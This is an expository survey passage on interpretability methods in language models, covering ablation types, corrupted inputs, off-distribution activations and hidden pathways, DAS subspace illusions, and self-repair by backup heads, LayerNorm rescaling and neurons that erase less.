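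One way to corrupt a multiple-choice question is to reorder the answer options so that the correct one gets a different letter, while leaving the question unchanged. A component that works out that the answer is "blue" could then have much the same activation on both prompts, so patching would mainly identify the components that connect "blue" to a letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two corruptions, one that swaps the correct symbol and one that swaps the correct content, and notes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

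Benchmarks fix the choice of corrupted input in advance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that supplied a set counterfactual for every input to keep the evaluation consistent. This makes methods easier to compare, but all the entries will miss whatever the pairs of inputs fail to reveal.

### An edge that carries only position

In a trained model, it is hard to be sure that a component that looks idle is in use. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) avoided this difficulty in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* by studying small transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out exactly. The researcher therefore knows what every part does.

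One of these models, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. The program needs only one MLP block and one attention head, and an edge (a direct connection) runs from the input to that head. The only information the head uses from this edge is the encoding of each token's position.

Position 3 has the same encoding in every string, so resampling the edge from another string replaces the positional information with an exact copy, and the output doesn't change. Setting the edge to zero destroys that information. The correct circuit therefore includes the edge under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, although the program is the same.

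The mismatch had already affected an evaluation by Conmy and colleagues, who tested three search algorithms using the zero-ablation circuits of two Tracr models as the right answers. All three algorithms used or approximated resampling, and none fully recovered the circuits. Miller and colleagues switched to the resample circuits as the right answers and also made two of the algorithms score individual edges instead of whole components. All three algorithms then recovered the circuits perfectly, but the improvement can't be attributed to the ablation alone because it followed both changes.

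### How far faithfulness scores move

Miller and colleagues also retested three published circuits from trained models. The models are older and much smaller than current ones, but the results show how large the changes can be.

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit retained 87% of the full model's logit difference when they mean-ablated the heads outside it at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated every edge outside the circuit, the median score rose to close to 150%, so the circuit produced a larger logit difference in favor of the right name than the full model did. Replacing the averages with activations from single prompts lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position, and some combinations gave scores below zero. Averaging over more prompts raised the scores, probably because an average over a few prompts is still biased towards particular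 wrong names.

The docstring circuit comes from a four-layer model that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. When its discoverers resampled the heads outside the circuit, the circuit was right on 58% of prompts, against 56% for the full model. In the retest, which ablated edges instead of heads, the circuit did much better with average activations than with resampled ones. Ablating everything outside the token positions named in the circuit also lowered its scores, which suggests that the model does relevant computation at other positions.

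The third circuit, from Pythia 2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the entire model reduced accuracy to about 33%, which is chance. Resampling it reduced accuracy to 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% when the rest of the model was resampled, but it scored far higher when the rest was mean-ablated. These results don't refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

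Only part of this variation comes from what the corrupted prompts share with the clean ones. The zero for the sports circuit looks more like spoofing, where the false answer overwhelms the circuit's own. Ablating heads and ablating edges give different results because they leave different amounts of the model intact. A test on whole heads keeps all the outgoing edges of each head in the circuit, including edges that the circuit leaves out.

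Later work confirms that this last choice matters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, mainly for a task that involves copying from an earlier sequence. Keeping all the outgoing edges of a circuit's components, instead of just the selected ones, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. On IOI the looser test had given the lower score, so no standard correction applies. Makou and colleagues also found that drawing the input tokens from rarer or more common words changed which edges the search selected, but they found no reliable evidence that the model computed the answer differently.

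### Noise against token replacement

A researcher can corrupt the original prompt by adding random noise to the vectors that encode its key words, instead of writing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this method with replacing the words with similar ones. They used denoising, which restores one part of the model at a time.

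When noise was used to corrupt factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", the effect of restoring groups of five neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL had a clear peak around layer 16. This matched an influential earlier claim that facts are recalled in the early-middle layers. The peak was hardly visible when words were replaced instead. It was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers were restored together.

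For IOI, they counted a head in GPT-2 small as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary". In another experiment they left the second "John" alone and replaced the first two names with random ones. With logit difference as the measure, they detected these heads:

| Class of head (number in the circuit) | Second "John" becomes "Mary" | Noise on second "John" | First two names become random |
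|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover (3) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative name mover (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| S-inhibition (4) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Duplicate-token (2) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Induction (2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On this measure, noise and replacement differ by a single head, and the choice of which word to corrupt matters far more. The gap between noise and replacement is wider on other measures. With KL divergence, corrupting with noise revealed only two S-inhibition heads and no name movers. It also made a head that normally helps detect the repeated name appear to harm performance.

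Zhang and Nanda suggest that corrupting different words traces different information, and that random names show where the model processes the values of the names. That explains why all the name movers appear. The S-inhibition heads are probably missing partly because the experiment restores activations in a run on the corrupted prompt. In "Anna, Peter … John", restoring these heads can steer the name movers towards the first name in the prompt, but that name is now "Anna". The name movers have no "Mary" to copy, so the restored signal can't bring back the right answer.

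Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't occur in normal use. On clean prompts, the name movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" produced the same pattern with the two names exchanged. With noise, the name movers split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

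They call this evidence tentative, and part of the gap may have a simpler cause. Changing "John" to "Mary" pushes the model toward the wrong name, and it reduced the probability of the right one to 0.03. Noise mostly removed the information favoring either name, and it reduced the probability only to 0.13, from 0.48 on clean prompts. A head that helps to overturn a false signal is not necessarily as good at restoring a missing one.

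Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words where possible, but they don't dismiss the results from noise as illusory. Replacement sometimes concentrates the effects more than noise does. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, it concentrated them up to four times more strongly.

### Whether different ablations just ask different questions

Miller and colleagues hold roughly that no choice of ablation is wrong, because each one tests something different. They write, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." They advise zero ablation if we want the IOI circuit to include whatever leads the model to predict that a name comes next, and mean ablation if we take that as given and want to know how the model picks the name.

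The two circuits for X-Proportion don't contradict each other, because one includes the step that works out the positions and the other starts with the positions already worked out. For the same reason, it is unfair to use a circuit defined by zero ablation to score an algorithm that resamples.

A model may still use an edge that is outside the resample circuit. X-Proportion reads positions through one such edge on every string, as its program requires. The resampling result shows only that this edge carries nothing that differs between the two strings, and the choice of corrupted input doesn't affect the unmodified run.

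A defender of this view could reply that "used" also needs a contrast. Different components may matter for why the model wrote "Mary" instead of "John" and for why it wrote a name instead of a verb. That seems right, but it doesn't remove the problem in IOI. Giving the people new names and exchanging their places both test why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", and both are scored by the same logit difference. Yet the duplicate-token and induction heads look almost irrelevant in the first experiment and essential in the second. To say that the experiments address different questions, we would have to describe the first as testing only the identity signal. Researchers could describe it that way only after discovering that there were two signals.

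A patch with no effect counts against a component only for the information that the corrupted input changed. Zhang and Nanda suggest corrupting different words in turn. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes while exploring, which also make noising less sensitive and denoising more sensitive. For testing a finished circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything in the hypothesis. This advice depends on guessing what the model might be tracking. Wang and colleagues varied position separately from identity but still could not say exactly what the position signal contains. They expected it to encode mostly the distance between the two mentions of "John", because the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, when they took the S-inhibition outputs from prompts with longer openings but the same distance.

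## Activations the model never produces, and the pathways they open

A corrupted input can vary the right information and still produce off-distribution activations, which no natural input would produce. Later components may respond to these activations in ways that play no part in the model's normal computation, so the route the network appears to use may be one that the ablation opened.

This can happen because the replacement value is unusual. Zero is often unusual, as it was for the register tokens in DINOv3. An average can be unusual too. In the worked example, B outputs only +1 or −1, so it never takes its average value of 0.

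Resampling can also create a combination of activations that the model never produces, even though each activation is one the model does produce. This happens because the resampled component takes its activation from another input while the other components still reflect the original. In the worked example, A is 4 + s and B is s, so the pair (A, B) is always (5, 1) or (3, −1). Half the time, resampling A creates (3, 1) or (5, −1), which no input produces.

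Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of the activation (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. Swapping coordinates always produces a natural activation only if the natural set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. Content-equivalent components are far from meeting this condition, because the value of one largely determines the value of the other.

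### A neuron that responds only to disagreement

An off-distribution activation can mislead a researcher if a later part of the network responds to it. Many neurons have a threshold. A ReLU neuron, for example, outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A signal that stays below the threshold on every natural input can cross it after an ablation.

Suppose the worked example also contains this neuron:

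N = max(0, (A − 4) − B − 1)

On natural inputs, A − 4 and B both equal s, so they cancel and N is max(0, −1) = 0. If the later component now clips (A − 4) + B + N, the intact model behaves exactly as before. But N becomes 1 when A − 4 is +1 and B is −1. The table lists the cases in which resampling makes A − 4 and B differ.

| Resampled component | Right answer | A indicates | B indicates | N | Output | Cost |
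|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| B | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Resampling causes a disagreement half the time, so the average performance drop is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Without neuron N, it was 0.5 for each. A now looks three times as important as B because of a neuron that never fires in the intact model. Mean ablation of either component leaves N at zero and still does not reduce performance.

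### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a patched activation divergent if it lies outside the set of natural activations for the class the patch is meant to produce. A hidden pathway is any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural activations in a given context but becomes active and influences behaviour under an intervention. Neuron N is a hidden pathway, and backup heads arguably are too.

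Divergence can be harmless. If ψ is some later computation and v is the change that took the activation off-distribution, v makes no difference to ψ when

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every natural activation x.

A divergence v is harmless if, for instance, the next weight matrix maps it to zero. Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway that undermines the researcher's claim, or when it changes behaviour only in contexts the researcher didn't test. Grant and colleagues judge harm relative to the claim, because the same change can be harmless to a claim about the model's output and harmful to a claim about an intermediate layer.

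A small network illustrates the pernicious case. It passes four numbers through three ReLU units and classifies an example as positive if the units' outputs sum to more than zero. There are two positive and two negative examples. Adding the difference between the two class averages to a negative example makes the network classify it as positive. For one of the two negative examples, however, the whole positive score comes from the third unit, which outputs zero on all four natural examples.

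As a check, they move this patched activation to the nearest point between the positive examples. The third unit becomes inactive and the classification no longer flips, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the flip. But that nearest point is the average of the two positive examples, and the network scores it zero even though it scores each example above zero. The average is also off-distribution, so the absence of a flip is weak evidence about the natural mechanism.

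Grant and colleagues then extend the network to show how tests can miss a hidden pathway. They add a third class, C, to which both the activated unit and a value supplied by the context contribute. The patch appears to work as intended while the context value is below 0.75, but above that the network predicts C. No natural input leads to C while the context value is below 1. Ruling out such hidden pathways would require testing every context, so they recommend reporting divergence and varying the context where possible.

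### How far common methods diverge

Grant and colleagues tested three methods in language models: adding an average difference between conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and patching directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains a direction, or a larger subspace, so that patching along it changes the model's answer as if a chosen variable had changed. They tested the first two methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the third on an earlier, 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama.

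Grant and colleagues measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from natural ones than a natural comparison set was. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods, since the distance includes harmless divergence.

The proposed remedy adds a penalty to DAS training that pulls each patched activation towards natural activations with the intended variable values. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on this penalty alone gave a distance of 0.007 along the relevant dimensions, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. Both versions produced the intended answer more than 99% of the time. In the seven-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing accuracy.

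Some evidence suggests that this helps. Across 30 training runs on synthetic data, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in how well the learned directions worked on new classes. But the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues say that a smaller distance does not guarantee the absence of hidden pathways. This is because a neuron like N, which depends on whether A and B disagree, can be activated by a small disagreement if its threshold is low.

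### Patching one direction inside a component

DAS can also make a component appear to carry information to the output when the intact model sends that information by another route. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Patching along a direction v of length 1 replaces only the part of an activation h that lies along v:

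h_patched = h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

where h′ is the activation from the other input.

Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates, d and r. Coordinate d is +1 or −1 depending on a label, but no later component reads it. Later components do read r, but r is 0 on every natural input. The activation is therefore (1, 0) for one label and (−1, 0) for the other, and neither adds anything to the output. Patching d, r or both has no effect.

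Now take v = (1, 1)/√2 and patch from label +1 to label −1:

- The difference h′ − h is (−2, 0).
- Its projection on v is −√2.
- Multiplying by v gives a change of (−1, −1).
- The patched activation is (1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1).

The value of r has changed from 0 to −1, so the output changes. The patch connected the variation in d to the effect of r. If the intact model's output reflects the label, that information must reach the output through some other component. A researcher who looked only at the output would count two routes, although the model uses only one.

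Makelov and colleagues found this effect in the IOI circuit. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which send the position signal, and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space cannot affect its output.

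Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a position direction in the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that later components don't read, which they approximated for the residual stream as the part the name movers don't read. The table gives the average reduction in logit difference when they patched between prompts with the names in opposite positions. A reduction above 100% means the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

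| Location | DAS direction | Direction without its unread part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-8 MLP neurons | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the direction's effect depends on its unread part, and patching all the neurons slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, the direction works almost as well without its unread part. All earlier contributions at that token position also pass through the stream, so no route at that position can bypass the patch.

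Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion to be common. An MLP between two communicating components receives the signal that passes between them, so some unread direction in its neurons will probably vary with that signal. The MLP's output weights can usually also write along the direction the later component reads. These are the equivalents of d and r. The MLP need not have learned anything about the task: when Makelov and colleagues replaced its weights with random ones, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect.

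They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could change the answer to "The Eiffel Tower is in", but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the model doesn't read. They also showed that such patches are closely related to a common way of editing facts by changing a model's weights. This could explain why that method works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

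### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, accept the geometry but reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations generally vary partly along unread directions, so a faithful direction can also have an unread part. Relying on that part would then not indicate a problem.

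Their main example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is x. The third coordinate carries the signal, but removing the part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shortened vector from x = 5 into x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the full effect.

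This result depends on not rescaling the vector to length 1, even though the patching formula assumes that length. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale it. They say rescaling would make the problem worse, but it restores the full output of 5. The illusory direction in this network also passes the rescaled test, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The toy network is too small for the test to separate faithful directions from illusory ones, but that doesn't explain the large difference between the MLP and the residual stream in GPT-2.

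Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. Patching the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when little has changed. For example, it halves if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average logit difference in IOI starts at about 3.5, so a 46.7% reduction is substantial. Makelov and colleagues had also argued that several components contribute to the signal, so patching one alone need not change the answer.

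The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so DAS could learn to return the second fact's answer without finding anything that works for other facts. This makes the experiment weaker evidence of how DAS performs when researchers train and test it properly. The IOI experiment, however, did use separate test prompts with different names and templates.

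Researchers still dispute whether the MLP contains a real but cancelled signal. The activation in the two-number example can also be described by p = (d + r)/√2 and q = (d − r)/√2. Both p and q track the label, and later components read their difference, so their effects cancel. Patching p alone breaks the cancellation. Both descriptions fit the same network, and Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of the true explanation that would rule out the second. They consider it unlikely because it would require almost exact cancellation in every MLP along the path.

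The choice of description matters less for determining which route the model uses. On natural inputs r is 0 under either description, so this component doesn't carry the label to the output. The direction may reveal latent causal structure, as Wu and colleagues argue, but that concerns what the network could do after an intervention.

### Planting hidden pathways

Hidden pathways are hard to test for in a trained model because nobody knows which interventions succeed through the natural mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, or "he" or "she" to match a noun such as "king".

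Each planted unit computes

a(x) = max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to an MLP block, u is a chosen direction and b is a threshold. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the highest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is silent on all of them. An intervention that pushes the activation past the threshold switches the unit on, and it then changes the scores of the possible answers. They planted 24 units at a time. If an intervention produced the intended answer but no longer did so with the planted units switched off, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success.

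The detector measures how much the model relies on unusual activity after the intervention. For each later MLP neuron, it records the range of activations on natural prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. It then repeats the intervention while keeping every neuron within its range. The score is how much this restriction reduces the model's preference for its answer, divided by the typical preference on natural prompts.

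Liu and Chen report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success produced by the wrong mechanism than to a genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The detector reached 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges. Liu and Chen also built pathways that spread their effect over 128 neurons and kept each neuron within its range, so that only the combination was unnatural. The table gives the range of results across models and tasks.

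| Method | Individual neurons leave their range | Only the combination is unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the patched activation from its nearest natural neighbour | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Holding later neurons within their ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activity close to natural patterns, then holding it in range | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

A patched activation's distance from natural activations is a poor guide to whether the patch worked through the right mechanism. On the pronoun task, patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were usually closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the right one, perhaps because a small change is enough to activate a planted pathway.

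The range test's high scores should be interpreted with some caution. Liu and Chen describe the pathways it detects as a sanity check, because these pathways have exactly the property it tests for. The scores are also averages over experimental set-ups with at least five wrong-mechanism successes. When Liu and Chen pooled the interventions, the scores for GPT-2 on pronouns fell to between 0.68 and 0.77. The test was least reliable when only the combination of activations was unnatural, which can happen when resampling one of two equivalent components.

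### What the planted pathways reveal

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when these pathways were visible in individual neurons, they supplied more than half of the preference for the new answer in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. DAS had found an easier way to change the answer than using the model's own mechanism. On subject–verb agreement, the share of such successes was only 0.2% to 7% in GPT-2, but it reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

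In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers largely stopped DAS from relying on planted pathways in the pronoun task. The share of successes that ran mainly through those pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When DAS was also barred from the directions that carried the genuine signal, it succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still depended mainly on the visible pathways despite the penalty.

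These experiments show that a high success rate for a trained patch is weak evidence about the natural mechanism if an easier pathway is available. They can't show how often trained models contain such pathways, because Liu and Chen chose where to put them and made them strong. Pushing a unit one natural standard deviation past its threshold moved the logit difference by about 3. The units were silent only on the benchmark's templated prompts, so "natural" here means natural for that task. A neuron that is silent on those prompts could have an ordinary function in other text.

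Liu and Chen looked for natural cases by applying the range test to the unmodified models. For full patches, average differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task depended heavily on neurons outside their usual ranges. On planted pathways, the same test caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when it kept every neuron in range. The low rate in the unmodified models is therefore good evidence against hidden pathways that push neurons out of range on these tasks, but almost no evidence against those that keep every neuron in range.

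Liu and Chen found some possible natural cases in Qwen2.5-7B. They excluded the main direction of variation and the direction that ordinary DAS had found, then trained DAS again. On subject–verb agreement, 49 of the 154 successes depended heavily on neurons outside their ranges. These neurons are active on ordinary prompts, so the intervention had pushed them too far rather than activating silent ones. Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates, because holding neurons in range can make later components compensate, and an unmodified model has no known pathway to switch off.

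## Backup components and self-repair after an ablation

Liu and Chen's hidden pathways switched on because they had been planted, but trained models also compensate for damage without such intervention. When a researcher ablates one component, later components change what they contribute, and the output partly recovers. This self-repair makes the ablated component look dispensable and can make a component that contributed little in the intact model look important.

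Self-repair requires something after the ablated component to change its contribution in response. The worked example shows no self-repair, because B outputs s whether or not a researcher ablates A.

### Total effect, direct effect and self-repair

Let Y(x) be the logit of the right next token on input x, and let r replace the activation of component C. Three quantities describe what happens:

- total effect: TE = Y(x; C ← r) − Y(x)
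- direct effect: DE = Y(x; C ← r, everything later held at its clean value) − Y(x)
- self-repair: SR = TE − DE

Both effects are changes in the logit, so a harmful ablation makes them negative. The direct effect counts only what C adds to the logit through the residual stream, while the total effect also includes how later components respond. Suppose an ablation removes a head's direct contribution of 0.5 logits, but the correct token's logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

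Rushing and Nanda (2024) use this definition for attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. A negative value for a helpful head means that later components got worse after the ablation. They call this breakage and leave it aside.

Researchers often skip the second run and estimate the direct effect from the clean run, by projecting the head's output onto the direction that raises the token's logit. This assumes the replacement adds nothing in that direction. The assumption holds exactly for zero ablation and on average for activations from unrelated text. It fails when the replacement comes from a prompt with the same answer, and the shortcut would then wrongly count the unchanged output as repair.

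### The discovery of the backup name movers

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether their IOI circuit was missing any copies of the name movers. When they ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over the prompts with three unrelated names, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then used path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen paths, to find the heads that now produced the answer. They replaced only the part of each head's output that reaches the logits without passing through another attention head. Before the ablation, this test had picked out the three name movers and the two negative name movers. Afterwards, heads that had pushed the output slightly toward the right name became the main contributors to it. The negative name movers also pushed less against the right name, and one of them, head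 10.7 (head 7 of layer 10), began to push toward it.

Wang and colleagues gave the label "backup name mover" to eight heads that had no other role in the circuit and whose effect after the ablation exceeded 2%. They call the choice of eight arbitrary. Four resemble ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the subject, and one attends to the second "John".

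Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't have changed their output when the name movers were ablated. The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and heads in the same layer run in parallel, so no head in layer 9 receives their output. Any change in the measured effect of 9.0 and 9.7 must have come from later MLP blocks or the final normalisation. A head therefore counts as a backup here if it has a large effect once the name movers are ablated, even if its own output hasn't changed.

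Measuring faithfulness did not reveal the backup heads. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the published circuit. Wang and colleagues found the backups only because they measured again after ablating the name movers. Later methods turned this idea into a systematic search.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that training with dropout had made GPT-2 small robust to missing components. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Dropout may contribute to self-repair in GPT-2, but self-repair can occur without it.

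They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they ablated every attention layer and every MLP layer, one at a time, at the last token and measured the logit of the model's preferred next word. They took replacement activations from 15 other prompts in the same dataset and averaged the 15 effects, because the effect of a single replacement varied widely.

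McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. This is surprising because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it, so the total effect should be at least as large. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 raised the preferred word's logit more than before, and the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

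In the intact model, the late MLP blocks often lowered the logit of the preferred word. They lowered it less after an ablation removed an attention layer that promoted that word. McGrath and colleagues call this lowering "erasure". Reduced erasure makes the ablated attention layer look less important, even if no other layer takes over its function.

To measure the whole response, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. The response was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was also fairly predictable across prompts. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating it to the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance, though this doesn't mean that 92% of the damage was repaired. Beyond layer 13 the slope of the line was always below one, so the output did not fully recover.

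Attention layers contributed more to the compensation after ablations in early layers, but after ablation at layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from MLP blocks erasing less.

Because the replacements came from other factual prompts, the ablation mainly removed what distinguishes one fact from another. Averaging the effects of 15 separate runs also differs from mean ablation, which averages the activations first and runs the model once.

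### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a large intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, so Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary training text. They used models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, with a million tokens for most models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared the head's direct effect with the change in the correct token's logit.

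One study found self-repair in many heads, mainly in later layers, but the amount differed greatly from head to head. To avoid mistaking noise for repair, the researchers concentrated on the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was largest. Averages over these tokens still hide large variation within a single head. In Pythia-410M, the same head could be almost fully repaired on one token and hardly at all on another. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit after ablation.

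Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one mechanism or follow simple rules. They are not very worried about what this means for circuit discovery, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, and a large component still stands out after losing much of its measured effect. But a component near the cut-off can be wrongly left out of the circuit, and repair may be complete on a narrow set of prompts such as IOI, where ablating all three name movers lowers the logit difference by 5%.

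### Repair by rescaling

Some heads showed self-repair even though no attention head or MLP block came after them. The cause was LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a factor S before the model converts the stream into logits. S is proportional to the stream's norm.

A head that strongly promotes the right token usually writes in much the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing its output shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller than S, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. For a head with nothing after it except LayerNorm, Rushing and Nanda derive

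TE = (S/S′ − 1) × Y(x) + (S/S′) × DE

Subtracting DE leaves the self-repair:

SR = (S/S′ − 1) × (Y(x) + DE)

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it and S/S′ is 1.02. Self-repair is then 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19, more than a third of the 0.5 lost by ablating the head. A ratio of about 1.05 would make up for all of it.

In this case no component has taken over the head's function, and no other route carries its information. Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can raise the top token's probability but can't change which token is most probable.

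The replacement value matters here because zero adds no length back to the residual stream, whereas an activation from other text adds some. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda counted how often the stream's scale shrank on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. It shrank on 90.66% of them under resampling, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. With another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token. For one head in GPT-2 small, however, all three ablations changed the scale by similar amounts.

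Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they present the figure only as a rough indication. The share can be enormous when the direct effect is small, so they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. They suggest either avoiding zero ablation or holding the LayerNorm factor at its clean value.

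### Neurons that erase less

Rushing and Nanda also traced MLP erasure to individual neurons. Suppose an early component P adds x to the right token's logit, and a later neuron N reads P's output and subtracts 0.7x. Together they add 0.3x. Zeroing P removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x rather than x, and self-repair is 0.7x.

P looks less important than its direct effect suggests because N stops opposing the right token after the ablation. N isn't a second route to the answer, since it never promoted that token.

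In trained models, a few such neurons can do much of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. These few neurons often had negative direct effects in the clean run, which became less negative after the ablation. However, roughly 40% of the neurons in the final layer also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out.

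The neurons that repair the effect of an ablation vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda took the tokens where self-repair was strongest and listed the ten neurons that contributed most to it on each token. No neuron appeared in more than 16% of the lists, so a search for one fixed backup would miss most of the repair.

Erasure and rescaling don't explain all self-repair. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components may work on the same task in turn, each reducing the error that remains. If a name mover hasn't moved the name, a later head that can do so may still receive the signal to move it. In support, they report that the backup name movers move names on other kinds of text, and start doing so when given the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read. On this view, the backup heads could already move names, and the ablation leaves an error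 for them to reduce. As evidence against it, they note that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired this way.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, reject the idea of recruitment, at least for the components they studied. They argue that later components already oppose the primary one in the intact model, in proportion to its signal, and that an ablation weakens this opposition by weakening the signal.

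To test this, they needed to vary the signal gradually instead of only removing it. They take pairs of prompts, x and x′, with opposite answers. If a component's activations on the two prompts are a(x) and a(x′), its midpoint and contrast are

m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

Replacing the activation on x with a value v then gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the clean activation unchanged, because m − a(x) is half of Δ. A dose of 0 makes the component neutral between the two answers, and a dose of −1 gives it the activation for the opposite answer.

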